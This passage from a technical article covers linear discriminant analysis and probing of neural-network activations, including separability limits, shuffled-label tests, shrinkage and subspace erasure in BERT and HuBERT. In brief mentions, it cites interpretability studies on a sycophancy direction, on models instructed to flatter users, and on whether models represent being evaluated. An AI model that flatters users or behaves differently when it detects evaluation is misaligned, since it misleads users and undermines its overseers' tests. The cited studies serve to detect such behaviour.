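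*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applied the output weights to the activations of every layer to see which token each layer favoured. The correct token typically ranked first from roughly the middle layers on, and later layers raised its probability. This is compatible with steady improvement across layers, which can still produce a sudden change in which token ranks first. If an analyst groups activations by the model's final answer for discriminant analysis, the groups in the early layers therefore reflect a choice that the network has often not yet made.

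Results from 2026 show that some distinctions in language models are far from collapse. If two classes had collapsed, nearly all the variance would lie along the line between their means, and a penalised probe would follow that line. Neither was true of the sycophancy direction in Gemma or the 150 linear probes described earlier. Those studies do not contradict Wu and Papyan, because they did not use next tokens as labels, but they show that an analyst cannot assume the mean difference and the discriminant direction are interchangeable. A kind of collapse does occur in the small transformers that Yan and colleagues trained on dice rolls, where the residual shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

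### Rare classes and saturated outputs

Unbalanced classes can undo the even spacing of the class means in ordinary classifiers too. Wu and Papyan describe research on *minority collapse*, in which severe enough imbalance makes the network's output weights for rare classes alike. The error from confusing a few rare examples is then too small to force the classes apart. An analyst who weights S_B by class size could easily miss this, because the rare classes hardly affect the leading directions.

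Output units that saturate weaken the argument in a different way. A linear output with a target of 1 has an error at 1.3, so training corrects activations that make the output too high as well as those that make it too low. A *sigmoid* output, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, gives 0.993 for a sum of 5 and 0.99995 for a sum of 10. Activations with these two sums can be far apart even though their outputs are almost equal, and almost no error remains to bring them together.

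The choice of loss determines how quickly the gradient shrinks as the outputs approach their targets. At a sum of 5, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the sum has magnitude 0.0067. The gradient of squared error has the slope of the sigmoid as an extra factor, which makes it about 150 times smaller (leaving out a constant factor of 2). Training with cross-entropy can therefore keep reducing the variation within classes long after the answers are right, as Papyan and colleagues observed, while a network with sigmoid outputs and squared error may stop with considerable variation left within its classes. Bullinaria's reading network also provides evidence against the expectation.

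### Training on the discriminant criterion itself

A network can also be trained directly for discriminant structure. In *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Dorfer, Kelz and Widmer (2015) trained image classifiers to maximise the eigenvalues λ of their last hidden layer instead of minimising the usual loss. Each training step computes the scatter matrices for a batch of images, solves the eigenvalue problem with 0.001 added to the diagonal of S_W, and adjusts all the network's weights to raise the eigenvalues. The batches have to be large enough to estimate a covariance matrix, so they used up to 1,000 images at a time, compared with 128 for cross-entropy.

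Dorfer and colleagues first tried maximising the average of all the eigenvalues, but training increased only the largest one. This pushed classes that were already separate further apart while their neighbours continued to overlap. Squared error avoids this weakness because λ/(1 + λ) has an upper limit, while λ does not. They solved the problem by maximising only the smallest eigenvalue and any others within 1 of it. At the start of training on one dataset, seven of the nine eigenvalues were close to zero. By the end, the separation was spread more evenly over the nine directions than in a network trained with cross-entropy.

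The table compares test errors for the same network design. In the middle column, an ordinary discriminant analysis of the last hidden layer replaces the output of a network trained with cross-entropy.

| Dataset (training images) | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, then discriminant analysis | Deep LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (50,000) | 0.37% | 0.39% | 0.29% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (50,000) | 7.10% | 7.19% | 7.29% |
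| STL-10, larger photographs (1,000) | 42.56% | 40.52% | 33.03% |

With 50,000 images, the choice of objective made little difference. The gap on MNIST is eight of the 10,000 test digits, and on CIFAR-10 cross-entropy was slightly better. The first two columns are also close at this training size, as one would expect if ordinary training had already arranged the last layer to suit discriminant analysis. Deep LDA had a large advantage only with 1,000 images, and most of that gain came from training on the criterion rather than from applying it afterwards.

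Lu (2021), in *Regularized Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, examined the ten units of such a hidden layer one at a time. Each unit separated a single class and left the other nine bunched together. Which class a unit separated could change from one training run to the next, because Fisher's criterion determines a subspace but doesn't assign classes to units. In the version trained with cross-entropy, the ten units were the class scores, so each unit had a fixed class.

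Lu then reduced the off-diagonal entries of S_W during training, so that each unit had to separate more classes on its own rather than in combination with others. Lu reports better accuracy with this method than with either Deep LDA or cross-entropy. For the original Deep LDA networks, classifying from the hidden layer was almost equally accurate with Dorfer and colleagues' boundaries, a newly fitted discriminant analysis, or the nearest class mean. The nearest-mean method ignores S_W, so correcting for within-class variation adds little accuracy once a network has been trained on the discriminant criterion.

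## Testing whether a separation is real and whether the network uses it

Discriminant analysis returns a best direction for any labels, even labels unrelated to the activations. An analyst therefore has to check whether the direction also separates the classes on inputs outside the sample, and whether the network's output depends on it. Bullinaria encountered both problems with his reading network, and two results from statistics explain most of his numbers.

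### Why a small sample always separates

Suppose we want a direction w that gives every activation in class A a score of 1 and every activation in class B a score of −1. With n activations, this gives n equations in p + 1 unknowns, which are a weight for each of the p hidden units and a constant. If p + 1 is at least n, the equations normally have a solution whatever the labels are. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this *complete data piling*, because each class projects onto a single point. The within-class scatter along w is then zero, so S_W has no inverse and Fisher's ratio is undefined along w.

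With more activations, the equations have no exact solution, but the best direction can still come close. For two classes, the best separation ratio equals the R² of a regression of the labels on the units, which is yᵀHy / yᵀy, where y holds the labels, shifted to sum to zero, and H is the matrix that turns labels into the regression's predictions. If the units vary independently, the diagonal of H sums to p. Each row of H sums to zero because we subtract each unit's mean in the regression, so the off-diagonal entries sum to −p.

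Now shuffle the labels at random, and let v be the average of their squares. At any position the squared label averages v. The product of the labels at two different positions averages −v/(n − 1), because the labels sum to zero. The average of yᵀHy is therefore

vp + [−v/(n − 1)] × (−p) = vpn/(n − 1)

Dividing by yᵀy, which is nv, gives

average best ratio for random groups = p/(n − 1)

This holds for any activations whenever n is greater than p. *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* (Soch, 2025) proves the same result for Gaussian noise, counting the constant as part of p. For the eight activations with discriminant direction (5, −4), the average is 2/7, or 0.29. With G classes, the separation ratios of all the directions add up to (G − 1)p/(n − 1) on average, and the leading direction accounts for more than an equal share of that sum.

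Two groups can also be completely separable when the ratio is well below 1. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways of dividing n points into two groups that a flat boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. If some separating boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old grouping extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. The boundaries that pass through a given point have one degree of freedom fewer, so

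C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

where d is the number of adjustable weights, here p + 1 because of the constant. Solving this and dividing by all 2ⁿ groupings gives a simple rule: the chance that a random grouping is separable equals the chance of getting at most p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half at n = 2(p + 1), and in a wide layer it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around that point.

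The count assumes the points have no special alignment. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that aligned points allow fewer separable groupings, and *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that no arrangement allows more than the count. The limit is about 602 points for a layer of 300 units and about 8,000 for a layer of 4,000 units.

### Long and short "i" in a reading network

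Bullinaria's network took a 13-letter window of a word as input and produced the sound of the middle letter. It learned all 2,998 one-syllable words in its training set and pronounced 98.8% of 166 made-up test words correctly. About 30 hidden units would have been enough, but he used 300 because he wanted to model brain damage, and a network with spare units loses little when a few fail.

He applied CDA to the long and short "i" in samples of three sizes, the middle one being the 511 activations described earlier.

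| Activations | True groups | Random groups | Predicted for random groups | Chance that random groups are separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1 | 1 |
| 511 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.59 | above 0.999 |
| 14,766 | 0.83 | not reported | 0.02 | practically 0 |

Both results were inevitable with 160 points. With 511, the result for the random groups was close to the formula's prediction. Soch's companion proof, *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025), implies a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 0.61 is an ordinary result for 300 numbers unrelated to the groups.

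The 0.98 for the true groups is more than twelve standard deviations above the prediction, so chance cannot explain it. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a rough correction, which multiplies the unexplained share of the variance by n/(n − p). This lowers 0.98 to about 0.95 and 0.61 to about 0.05.

Even when the classes really differ, the direction found to separate them may be unreliable. When Bullinaria tried the direction on words and made-up words outside the training set, it failed to classify them properly, even where the network pronounced them correctly. In 300 dimensions, 511 points constrain a boundary only loosely. By another of Cover's results, if the labels are random but separable, almost every new point is ambiguous, meaning that some separating boundaries put it in one class and some in the other. With 14,766 points, only about 2% of new points would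 be ambiguous.

Bullinaria therefore generated 14,766 words and made-up words by combining consonant clusters with "i", "ia", "ie" or "y", with or without a final "e". The ratio fell to 0.83, and the classes overlapped. About 43% of the items fell in the shared range, with 2,454 long-"i" items scoring above the lowest short one and 3,828 short-"i" items scoring below the highest long one. That percentage overstates how poorly the classes separate, because a few extreme items can stretch the shared range. A ratio of 0.83 puts the class means at least 4.4 within-class standard deviations apart, so if the scores were bell-shaped, a single well-placed cut would misclassify only one or two items in a hundred. Exception words such as "give" and "pint" caused much of the overlap.

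Overfitting explains little of the fall from the corrected 0.95 to 0.83. The more likely reason is that the generated items were more varied than real English words. A ratio can change when the population of inputs changes.

### Forcing the classes apart

Bullinaria next adjusted the direction w using the items it misclassified. For each one, he moved w a small step towards the item's activation if its score was too low, or away from it if the score was too high. He repeated this until w classified all 14,766 items correctly, at which point the ratio was 0.73.

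That success proves little, because the network distinguishes the two sounds by comparing two weighted sums of the same hidden units, so a separating direction had to exist. A better test is whether the items near the boundary are the ones for which the network's output is least decisive. Bullinaria checked this and found a very poor correlation.

The same procedure also separated random groups, with a ratio of 0.49. Bullinaria does not state which set of points he used, but it cannot have been the full 14,766, because no direction would have separated random groups of that size and the best ratio would have been about 0.02. He also mentions an intermediate set of 942 items, but the predicted ratio for that set is 0.32, which is also too low. The 511 training items fit well, because random groups of that size are almost always separable and an adjusted direction must have a lower ratio than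 the 0.61 that CDA found. The chapter reports the 0.49 directly after the result for 14,766 items, which makes it look like stronger evidence against the large-sample direction than it is.

In a second network with 30 hidden units, the classes overlapped after CDA, with a ratio of 0.75, and the adjustment separated them, with a ratio of 0.69. The adjustment could no longer separate random groups. Bullinaria concluded that the roughly 270 spare units in the larger network had supplied noise that the procedure could exploit.

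By Cover's count, the number of examples per unit is what matters. The limit is about 62 points for 30 units and about 602 for 300 units, even if every unit is essential. Spare units contribute because the calculation does not depend on how much they vary. A unit that varies by a thousandth gives the analyst as much freedom as one that varies by 1, since a larger weight makes up the difference.

### Angles to the output weights

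For the last hidden layer, there is an obvious standard of comparison. The output weights for short "i" minus those for long "i" give the direction along which the network itself distinguishes the two sounds. Bullinaria measured the angles between this direction and the ones he had fitted:

| Network | CDA direction | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hidden units | 113° | 63° |
| 30 hidden units | 24° | 3° |

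He concluded that CDA does not reliably show how a network works. He attributed this to training, which pushes the nearest members of the two classes apart but does little to reduce the spread inside each class, because sigmoid outputs saturate. The classes separated cleanly along the network's own direction but stayed widely spread, with a ratio of 0.72.

This fits his explanation, though any direction other than the CDA direction must have a lower ratio on the same data. The angles are also weaker evidence than they appear. The scores along a discriminant direction are the regression's predictions, up to a shift and a change of scale, and the part of the labels that the regression leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every unit. For any other direction v, it follows that

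correlation between the scores along v and w = √(ratio along v / ratio along w)

provided that w is the discriminant direction and both point the same way. For the eight activations, (1, 0) and (5, −4) have ratios of 0.44 and 0.69, so their scores correlate at 0.80. If Bullinaria's ratios of 0.72 and 0.83 refer to the same items, the scores along the output weights and the CDA direction correlate at 0.93. Even if they do not, the correlation is at least √0.72 = 0.85 for a CDA direction fitted to the items that gave the 0.72, because no ratio exceeds 1.

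Part of this agreement arises because both directions separate the classes. To measure the agreement within the classes, we replace each ratio with its λ, which gives √(2.57/4.88) = 0.73. This is high for directions 113° apart, but the two can still differ a lot in which items they place near the boundary.

Two directions can be far apart in angle and still give highly correlated scores, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (2, 3) and (2, −3) are 113° apart, yet their scores correlate at 0.96 because unit 1 supplies nearly all the variation in both. Directions separated by a small angle can also have less correlated scores than the angle suggests. In the same layer, (0, 1) and (0.1, 1) are 6° apart, but their scores correlate at 0.71. Kobak and colleagues avoid this problem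 in their study of monkey neurons by reporting the angles between axes and the correlations between scores separately.

To predict how an edit would change the output, an analyst should look at the angle between the two directions rather than the correlation between their scores, which is the measure to use for reading the class from the activations. Adding (2, −3) to an activation changes its score along (2, 3) by 2 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −5, even though the scores along these two directions rise together across natural inputs. Similarly, if both of Bullinaria's directions point from long "i" to short "i", moving an activation along the CDA direction would push the network towards the long sound.

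Bullinaria also used the output weights to make predictions that he could compare with human reading. The words closest to the boundary were mostly exceptions such as "pint", words such as "hive" whose spelling pattern has exceptions, and words such as "wind" that have two pronunciations. In his model the output builds up more slowly for such words, which broadly agrees with how long people take to name them. When he damaged the network by shrinking all its weights, rare exception words tended to cross the boundary first. This resembles surface dyslexia, in which people lose irregular words but keep regular ones.

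### Held-out examples

The simplest protection against a false separation is to fit the direction w and the cut-off on training examples, then compute the scores, the separation ratio and the errors on held-out examples without refitting. If the labels are random, the average ratio on m held-out examples is only 1/(m − 1), because w was not fitted to them.

If the sample is too small to divide, the analyst can leave out one example at a time. The direction (5, −4) separates all eight activations. When we leave out each activation in turn, refit the direction and place the cut halfway between the class means, we classify only six of the eight correctly. The errors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two points closest to the boundary.

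The choice of held-out examples also matters. If "tint" is in the training set and "mint" is in the test set, the test example is hardly new. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, collected activations from three language models under pairs of opposing instructions, such as to flatter the user or not to. Weighting both classes equally, their probes classified an average of 89.3% of examples correctly when whole questions were held out and 88.0% when whole instruction templates were held out. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out entire types of scenario, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising a familiar kind of event.

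Razdan and Balamurugan's results also show that a probe can work on new data even when it is fitted on few examples in many dimensions. They fitted each probe on just 40 activations with at least 1,536 entries each, and a flat boundary can normally separate that few points however they are labelled. A post on the *curse of dimensionality* on the pattern-recognition site 37steps objects that Cover's theory treats all labellings as equally likely, when real ones are not. Cover's count shows how little a perfect separation of the training data proves, but it does not predict how well a fitted direction will do on new data.

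### Shuffled labels

Bullinaria recommended random groups as a way to estimate how far a direction can be trusted. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) describes the formal version, a permutation test. For discriminant analysis it has four steps:

1. Fit the direction with the real labels and record the separation ratio.
2. Shuffle the labels, leave the activations as they are, and fit the direction again.
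3. Repeat this many times, for instance 1,000, to get the range of ratios that chance produces.
4. Count how often a shuffle does at least as well as the real labels. If it happens in fewer than, say, 5% of cases, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Refitting in step 2 is essential. If the analyst shuffled the labels but kept the original direction, the ratios would be tiny, and nearly any result would look impressive by comparison.

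We can try every possible shuffle of the eight activations, since there are only 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. The best ratios average exactly 2/7, which matches the formula. Three of the 35 groupings reach 0.69 or more: the real one, the grouping by the sign of unit 1 with 0.74, and the grouping by the sign of unit 2 with 0.86. The p-value is therefore 3/35, or 8.6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold even though the real grouping separates the eight points completely.

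Researchers who study language models usually combine shuffling with held-out data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* shuffles only the training labels and scores the probe on the true test labels. A result clearly above chance would point to a fault in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training set. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ran a shuffled-label control on 13 models, using a probe that sorted inputs into three classes by the evidence available to the model. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly the one third expected from guessing.

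The shuffled runs must also repeat every choice made with the real labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a medical question correctly. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, and shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer for shuffled labels reached 0.622 in one case. If the analyst picks the best layer for the real labels, the same must be done for each shuffle, which makes the gap between real and shuffled scores much smaller.

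Shuffling labels assumes that the examples are interchangeable, but activations from the same text are not. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks that keep track of a changing state, such as whether they have seen an odd or even number of 1s. For each control, it moved the whole series of labels from one sequence to another, which preserved any link between a label and its position. Shuffling individual labels would have broken that link, so a probe that had learned only the position could have looked better than chance. On the odd-or-even task, control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

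Hewitt and Liang proposed a different control for words. Each word gets its own random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the accuracy on these labels from the accuracy on the real ones and calls the difference *selectivity*. If a probe identifies nouns with 95% accuracy but learns the random labels with 90% accuracy, most of its success could come from recognising individual words. An ordinary shuffle would not reveal this, because it gives the same word different labels in different places.

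Random directions are a weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models represent the difference between being evaluated and being in ordinary use. Random directions gave an AUROC near 0.5 in every layer, compared with at least 0.7 for the fitted ones. This shows that an arbitrary direction does not separate the two kinds of input. It does not show how much fitting contributed to the higher AUROC, because the random directions were not fitted to any data.

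### Shrinkage and fewer dimensions

Held-out data and shuffles detect a bad direction, but they do not improve it. One way to improve it is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated within-class covariance C_W with

(1 − a)C_W + a · v̄ · I

where v̄ is the average variance of the units, I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a is a number from 0 to 1. With a = 0 nothing changes. With a = 1 the direction becomes the mean difference. For the eight activations, a = 0.5 halves the entries off the diagonal and turns (5, −4) into (5, −2).

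Any a above 0 makes the matrix invertible and reduces the weight on directions that happen to have little spread in the sample. Razdan and Balamurugan had 100 activations per class in spaces of 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions, so their estimate of C_W had rank at most 198. They used *oracle approximating shrinkage*, a formula that computes a from the data. Alternatively, the analyst can try several values of a, keep the one that works best on held-out examples, and run the final test on a further set.

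More shrinkage is not always better. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) considers the extreme case where the dimension grows while the sample stays small. In that case, some directions gather even new data into two separate piles, and finding the direction with the widest gap can require negative shrinkage. Tests with shuffled labels are still necessary when shrinkage is used. With far more units than examples, even the plain mean difference can separate random groups, because each activation contributes to its own class mean.

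Another remedy is to run PCA first, keep k components and apply discriminant analysis to those. Both formulas then use k in place of p. With 160 activations and 20 components, the average ratio for random groups falls from 1 to 0.13, and almost no random grouping is separable. According to the post on 37steps, an old rule of thumb derived from Cover's result is that the number of features should be at most half the number of examples. That limit is far too loose for a test of separation, because with 160 activations and 80 components the average ratio for random groups is 0.5, and more than half of the random groupings are completely separable.

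PCA can also discard the difference the analyst is looking for. The direction that separated sycophantic answers in Gemma held only 0.1% of the variance, so a 99% cut-off might well have removed it. A poor result after PCA may therefore mean only that the class difference lies in the discarded components, and the analyst should try several values of k. Random projection is an alternative that does not favour high-variance directions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compressed each activation to 64 random combinations of its units to see how much information about the label remained.

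### Stability across samples

A direction that changes with every new sample is a poor basis for an interpretation, even if it classifies well each time. To test whether a direction is stable, the analyst divides the examples into two halves, fits a direction on each, and repeats this with many different divisions. Comparing the two directions by angle has the difficulty described above, so it is better to project a third set of examples onto both directions and correlate the scores within each class. If each fit produces several discriminant directions, the analyst should compare the subspaces they span instead of the individual directions.

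A stable direction is not enough to show that a separation is real. When we left out the eight activations one at a time, the refitted direction never moved more than 8° from (5, −4), although two of the eight predictions were wrong and the permutation test gave 8.6%. The directions were bound to be similar, since any two samples shared six of their seven activations. Resampling also cannot reveal a bias that all the samples share.

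### Separations that come from the inputs

A separation can pass all of these tests and still reflect something other than the intended class. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring a consequence, a general rule or the best explanation). At layer 32 of 41, the probes classified every held-out example correctly. None of 5,000 shuffles came close, so the p-value was below 0.0002. But the three kinds of problem also came in different formats, which explained the entire separation. The model's reasoning did not vary with the supposed mode.

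Shuffling could not have exposed this, because it breaks the activations' link to the format as well as their link to the reasoning mode. Held-out examples did not help either, since they had the same formats. The remedy is to compare the probe with a classifier that has no access to the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* trains one on strings of three to five characters from the input text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies how to detect test questions that were in a model's training data, calls for the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, the separation is not evidence that the network has computed anything beyond those surface differences. Where possible, the analyst should also use inputs in which the class and the format vary independently.

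### What replaces the output weights in earlier layers

A real separation along a direction w does not show that the network uses w. In the last hidden layer, the analyst can compare w with the difference between the output weights for two classes. Earlier layers have no such weights, because their activations pass through more layers before reaching the output.

The closest substitute is the gradient. Let s_A and s_B be the network's final scores for two answers, before any sigmoid or similar function, and let h be an activation in an earlier layer. The gradient g lists how fast s_A − s_B changes as each entry of h changes, so a small edit δ to h changes the difference by approximately gᵀδ. Software for training networks computes g automatically. In the last hidden layer, g equals the difference between the two answers' output weights, whatever the input. In earlier layers g varies from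 input to input, so the analyst has to compute it for many inputs and compare w with the whole collection. The comparison uses w rather than its pattern because w and g both consist of weights applied to an activation.

Averaging gradients can hide a direction the network depends on. In the example of English and French inputs, two rectifiers added up to the absolute value of unit 2. The gradient of that sum with respect to unit 2 is 1 when the unit is positive and −1 when it is negative, so it averages to zero over the eight inputs. Averaging the outer product ggᵀ of each gradient g avoids this cancellation, because g and −g have the same outer product. The leading eigenvectors of this average are the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

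Some researchers apply the output weights directly to earlier layers, as *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement* did. This is reasonable only if a direction means much the same thing in the earlier layer as in the last one. Transformers partly meet that condition, because each layer adds its result to a running total, and the output weights are applied to the final total. If the two layers differ too much, the analyst can fit a linear map M that predicts the last hidden activation from the earlier one and compare w with Mᵀ(u_A − u_B), where u_A and u_B are the output weights for the two answers. But M is fitted by regression, so it can pick up correlations that play no part in the network's computation, and it needs the same checks on held-out data as w.

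Gradients come from the network's actual computation, but they describe only the effects of very small changes. A larger change can switch rectifiers on or off, which alters the gradient, so the decisive test is to edit the activation along w and observe the output.

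## Discriminant subspaces compared with other methods in text and speech models

An edit along a direction w can show that the network uses w, but other directions may hold the same class information. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for such duplicates in one text model and one speech model by comparing discriminant analysis with four other ways of finding a class subspace.

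### Four measures of a class subspace

Suppose an analyst has fitted a subspace to one label, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Naowarat and colleagues split every activation into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it. They train linear probes on each part, both for that label and for another one, such as profession. This gives four numbers:

- *Retention* is the accuracy for gender inside the subspace.
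- *Leakage* is the accuracy for gender outside it.
- *Purity* is the error rate for profession inside the subspace. High purity means that a probe cannot read profession there.
- *Interference* is the error rate for profession outside the subspace. It rises if removing the subspace damages information about profession.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. Retention should match the accuracy of a probe on the whole activation, and leakage should be no higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

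The eight activations with discriminant direction (5, −4) are an example. The main label is the network's answer. The other label is question or statement, and questions have positive values on unit 2. The table uses the best cut in each case.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant direction (5, −4) | 8 of 8 right | 6 of 8 right | 3 of 8 wrong | 1 of 8 wrong |
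| Mean difference (1, 0) | 6 of 8 right | 4 of 8 right | 2 of 8 wrong | 0 of 8 wrong |
| Best possible | 8 of 8 right | 4 of 8 right | 4 of 8 wrong | 0 of 8 wrong |

Removing (5, −4) leaves each activation's position along (4, 5), where the class means still differ. Removing the mean difference leaves only unit 2, which has the same four values in both classes. The mean difference is therefore the better direction to remove when deleting the answer, although the discriminant direction is better for reading it.

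Naowarat and colleagues compared these methods:

- *Logistic regression* uses the space spanned by the probe's weights for each class.
- *Discriminant analysis* uses the eigenvectors of S_W⁻¹S_B.
- *PCA of class means* uses the principal directions of the means alone.
- *Covariance with labels* uses the covariance between the activations and a 0-or-1 label for each class. For class g this is (n_g/n)(m_g − m), so the method gives the space spanned by the offsets of the class means.
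- *LEACE*, a method for concept erasure, reads the label along the discriminant directions but removes it along the offsets of the class means.
- *Random directions*, one per class, provide a baseline.

LEACE should therefore have the same retention and purity as discriminant analysis, and the same leakage and interference as covariance with labels. In the published results for HuBERT and the original BERT, the corresponding figures agree to within 0.3 percentage points, so LEACE's only advantage over discriminant analysis is in what it removes.

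The data were split into three parts, one for fitting the subspace, one for training the probes and one for scoring them. Earlier studies of erasure often fitted the subspace and trained the probes on the same examples. LEACE guarantees zero leakage in that case, but not on new data.

### Gender and profession in BERT

The text model, BERT, produced one activation vector for each short biography in a large set. Each biography had one of two gender labels and one of 28 profession labels. All figures are percentages.

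| Method | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 |
| PCA of class means | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 |
| Covariance with labels | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 |
| Random directions | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 |
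| Best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 |

(Some retention figures exceed the supposed best because a probe with few inputs generalises better than one that uses the whole activation.)

A probe could read gender almost perfectly from a single discriminant direction in BERT's activations, yet deleting that direction lowered a new probe's accuracy only from 99.1% to 99.0%. A probe could read gender equally well from the direction between the class means, but deleting that one lowered accuracy to 58.2%. BERT therefore has at least two different directions from which a probe can read gender.

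An example with two units shows how this happens. Suppose the units vary independently within each class, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the class means differ by 3 on unit 1 and by 30 on unit 2. Each unit alone separates the classes by three standard deviations. The discriminant direction is (3, 0.3), which is nearly unit 1 alone, because unit 2 has a hundred times the within-class variance. This direction separates the classes by 4.2 standard deviations, but after it is deleted, the remaining direction, (−1, 10), still separates them by 2.97. The mean difference, (3, 30), is close to unit 2 and at 79° to the discriminant direction. It separates the classes by 3.03 standard deviations, and deleting it makes the class means equal.

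A claim about "the" subspace of a class may not hold for another subspace that also retains the class. If one gender direction is at right angles to the direction for another property, a second direction that retains gender may be at quite a different angle. The right angle alone therefore doesn't show that the model keeps the two properties apart. Naowarat and colleagues point out that earlier studies of the structure of class subspaces typically chose them for high retention. Chang, Tu and Bergen, for example, applied discriminant analysis to the multilingual model XLM-R to describe how it represents languages and positions in a text. Naowarat and colleagues argue that conclusions from such studies are reasonable only after a leakage test.

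If the analyst deletes a subspace by perpendicular projection, the class means coincide afterwards only if the subspace contains all their offsets from the overall mean. The smallest subspace that passes the leakage test is therefore the one spanned by those offsets. It ignores the spread within classes, so it can retain less than discriminant analysis. For profession, the subspaces based on class means retained about 72%, compared with 76% for discriminant analysis.

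They also mixed profession with gender. A probe on either of them got gender wrong 0.8% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a probe on the discriminant subspace and 46.5% for guessing. If one profession in the data has more women than another, the means of the two professions differ partly by gender, and a method that uses only the means cannot correct for this. Deleting these subspaces raised the error for gender from 0.9% to about 15%. The error was 0.8% after deleting the discriminant subspace, but this is only a small advantage because that deletion also left most of the information about profession in place.

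In the reverse test, by contrast, the discriminant direction for gender had the best possible purity and interference scores with respect to profession. One dimension can hardly distinguish 28 professions, and deleting it removes little information besides gender. An analyst who ran only this test would conclude that gender and profession were fully separate, so both subspaces need testing.

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the comparison on versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict profession. A random 28-dimensional subspace now retained profession as well as the whole activation did, at 84.1%. Discriminant analysis retained 84.4%, only 0.3 points more, so its high score is little evidence that the method worked. LEACE also leaked more than before, with accuracies of 68.5% for gender and 38.0% for profession, compared with 53.5% and 30.0% from guessing.

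### Speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT

The speech model was HuBERT, a transformer that learns from recordings without transcripts. Naowarat and colleagues took activations from its 11th layer for short slices of recorded audiobooks. They labelled each slice with one of 39 speech sounds and one of 40 speakers. They used the same sounds to fit the subspaces and to train and score the probes, but they fitted the subspaces on a different set of speakers from the 40 used for the probes.

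| Method | Sound retention | Sound leakage | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 |
| Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| PCA of class means | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 |
| Covariance with labels | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| Random directions | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 |
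| Best possible | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 |

A probe identified speech sounds more accurately from what remained after the discriminant subspace was removed (86.0%) than from the subspace itself (82.5%). The subspace has at most 38 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and the other 730 or more evidently contain the same distinctions. The probe was much less accurate on what remained after LEACE (29.6%), but still well above the 7.8% expected from guessing.

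Correcting for within-class scatter helped when the classes were speakers. Discriminant analysis retained 48.8%, compared with 18.1% for PCA of class means. The within-class scatter for speakers includes the differences between the sounds each person makes, and S_W⁻¹ turns the directions away from these differences. Without the correction, the "speaker" subspace was a better guide to the sound than to the speaker, and a probe identified the sound correctly 61.3% of the time. In the discriminant subspace, accuracy for the sound fell to 11.7%.

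Even so, 48.8% is far below the 79.9% that a probe reached on the whole activation. Naowarat and colleagues suspected that the subspace suited only the 40 people whose voices had defined it. To check, they fitted a subspace on the same speakers as the probes, and both retention and leakage came close to their best values. They ran this test only with LEACE. Discriminant analysis should retain information about the speakers it was fitted on equally well, because both methods extract the label from the same directions. This reasoning doesn't extend to leakage, and discriminant analysis leaked heavily in the tests with gender and speech sounds, even though the subspace and the probes used the same classes.

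More speakers helped, but only up to a point. With 1,172 people and a subspace of 40 dimensions, LEACE's retention on new speakers rose to 60.9%. Larger subspaces did better but took in more of the information about sounds:

| Dimensions, out of 768 | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Purity (errors on sounds inside) | Interference (errors on sounds outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
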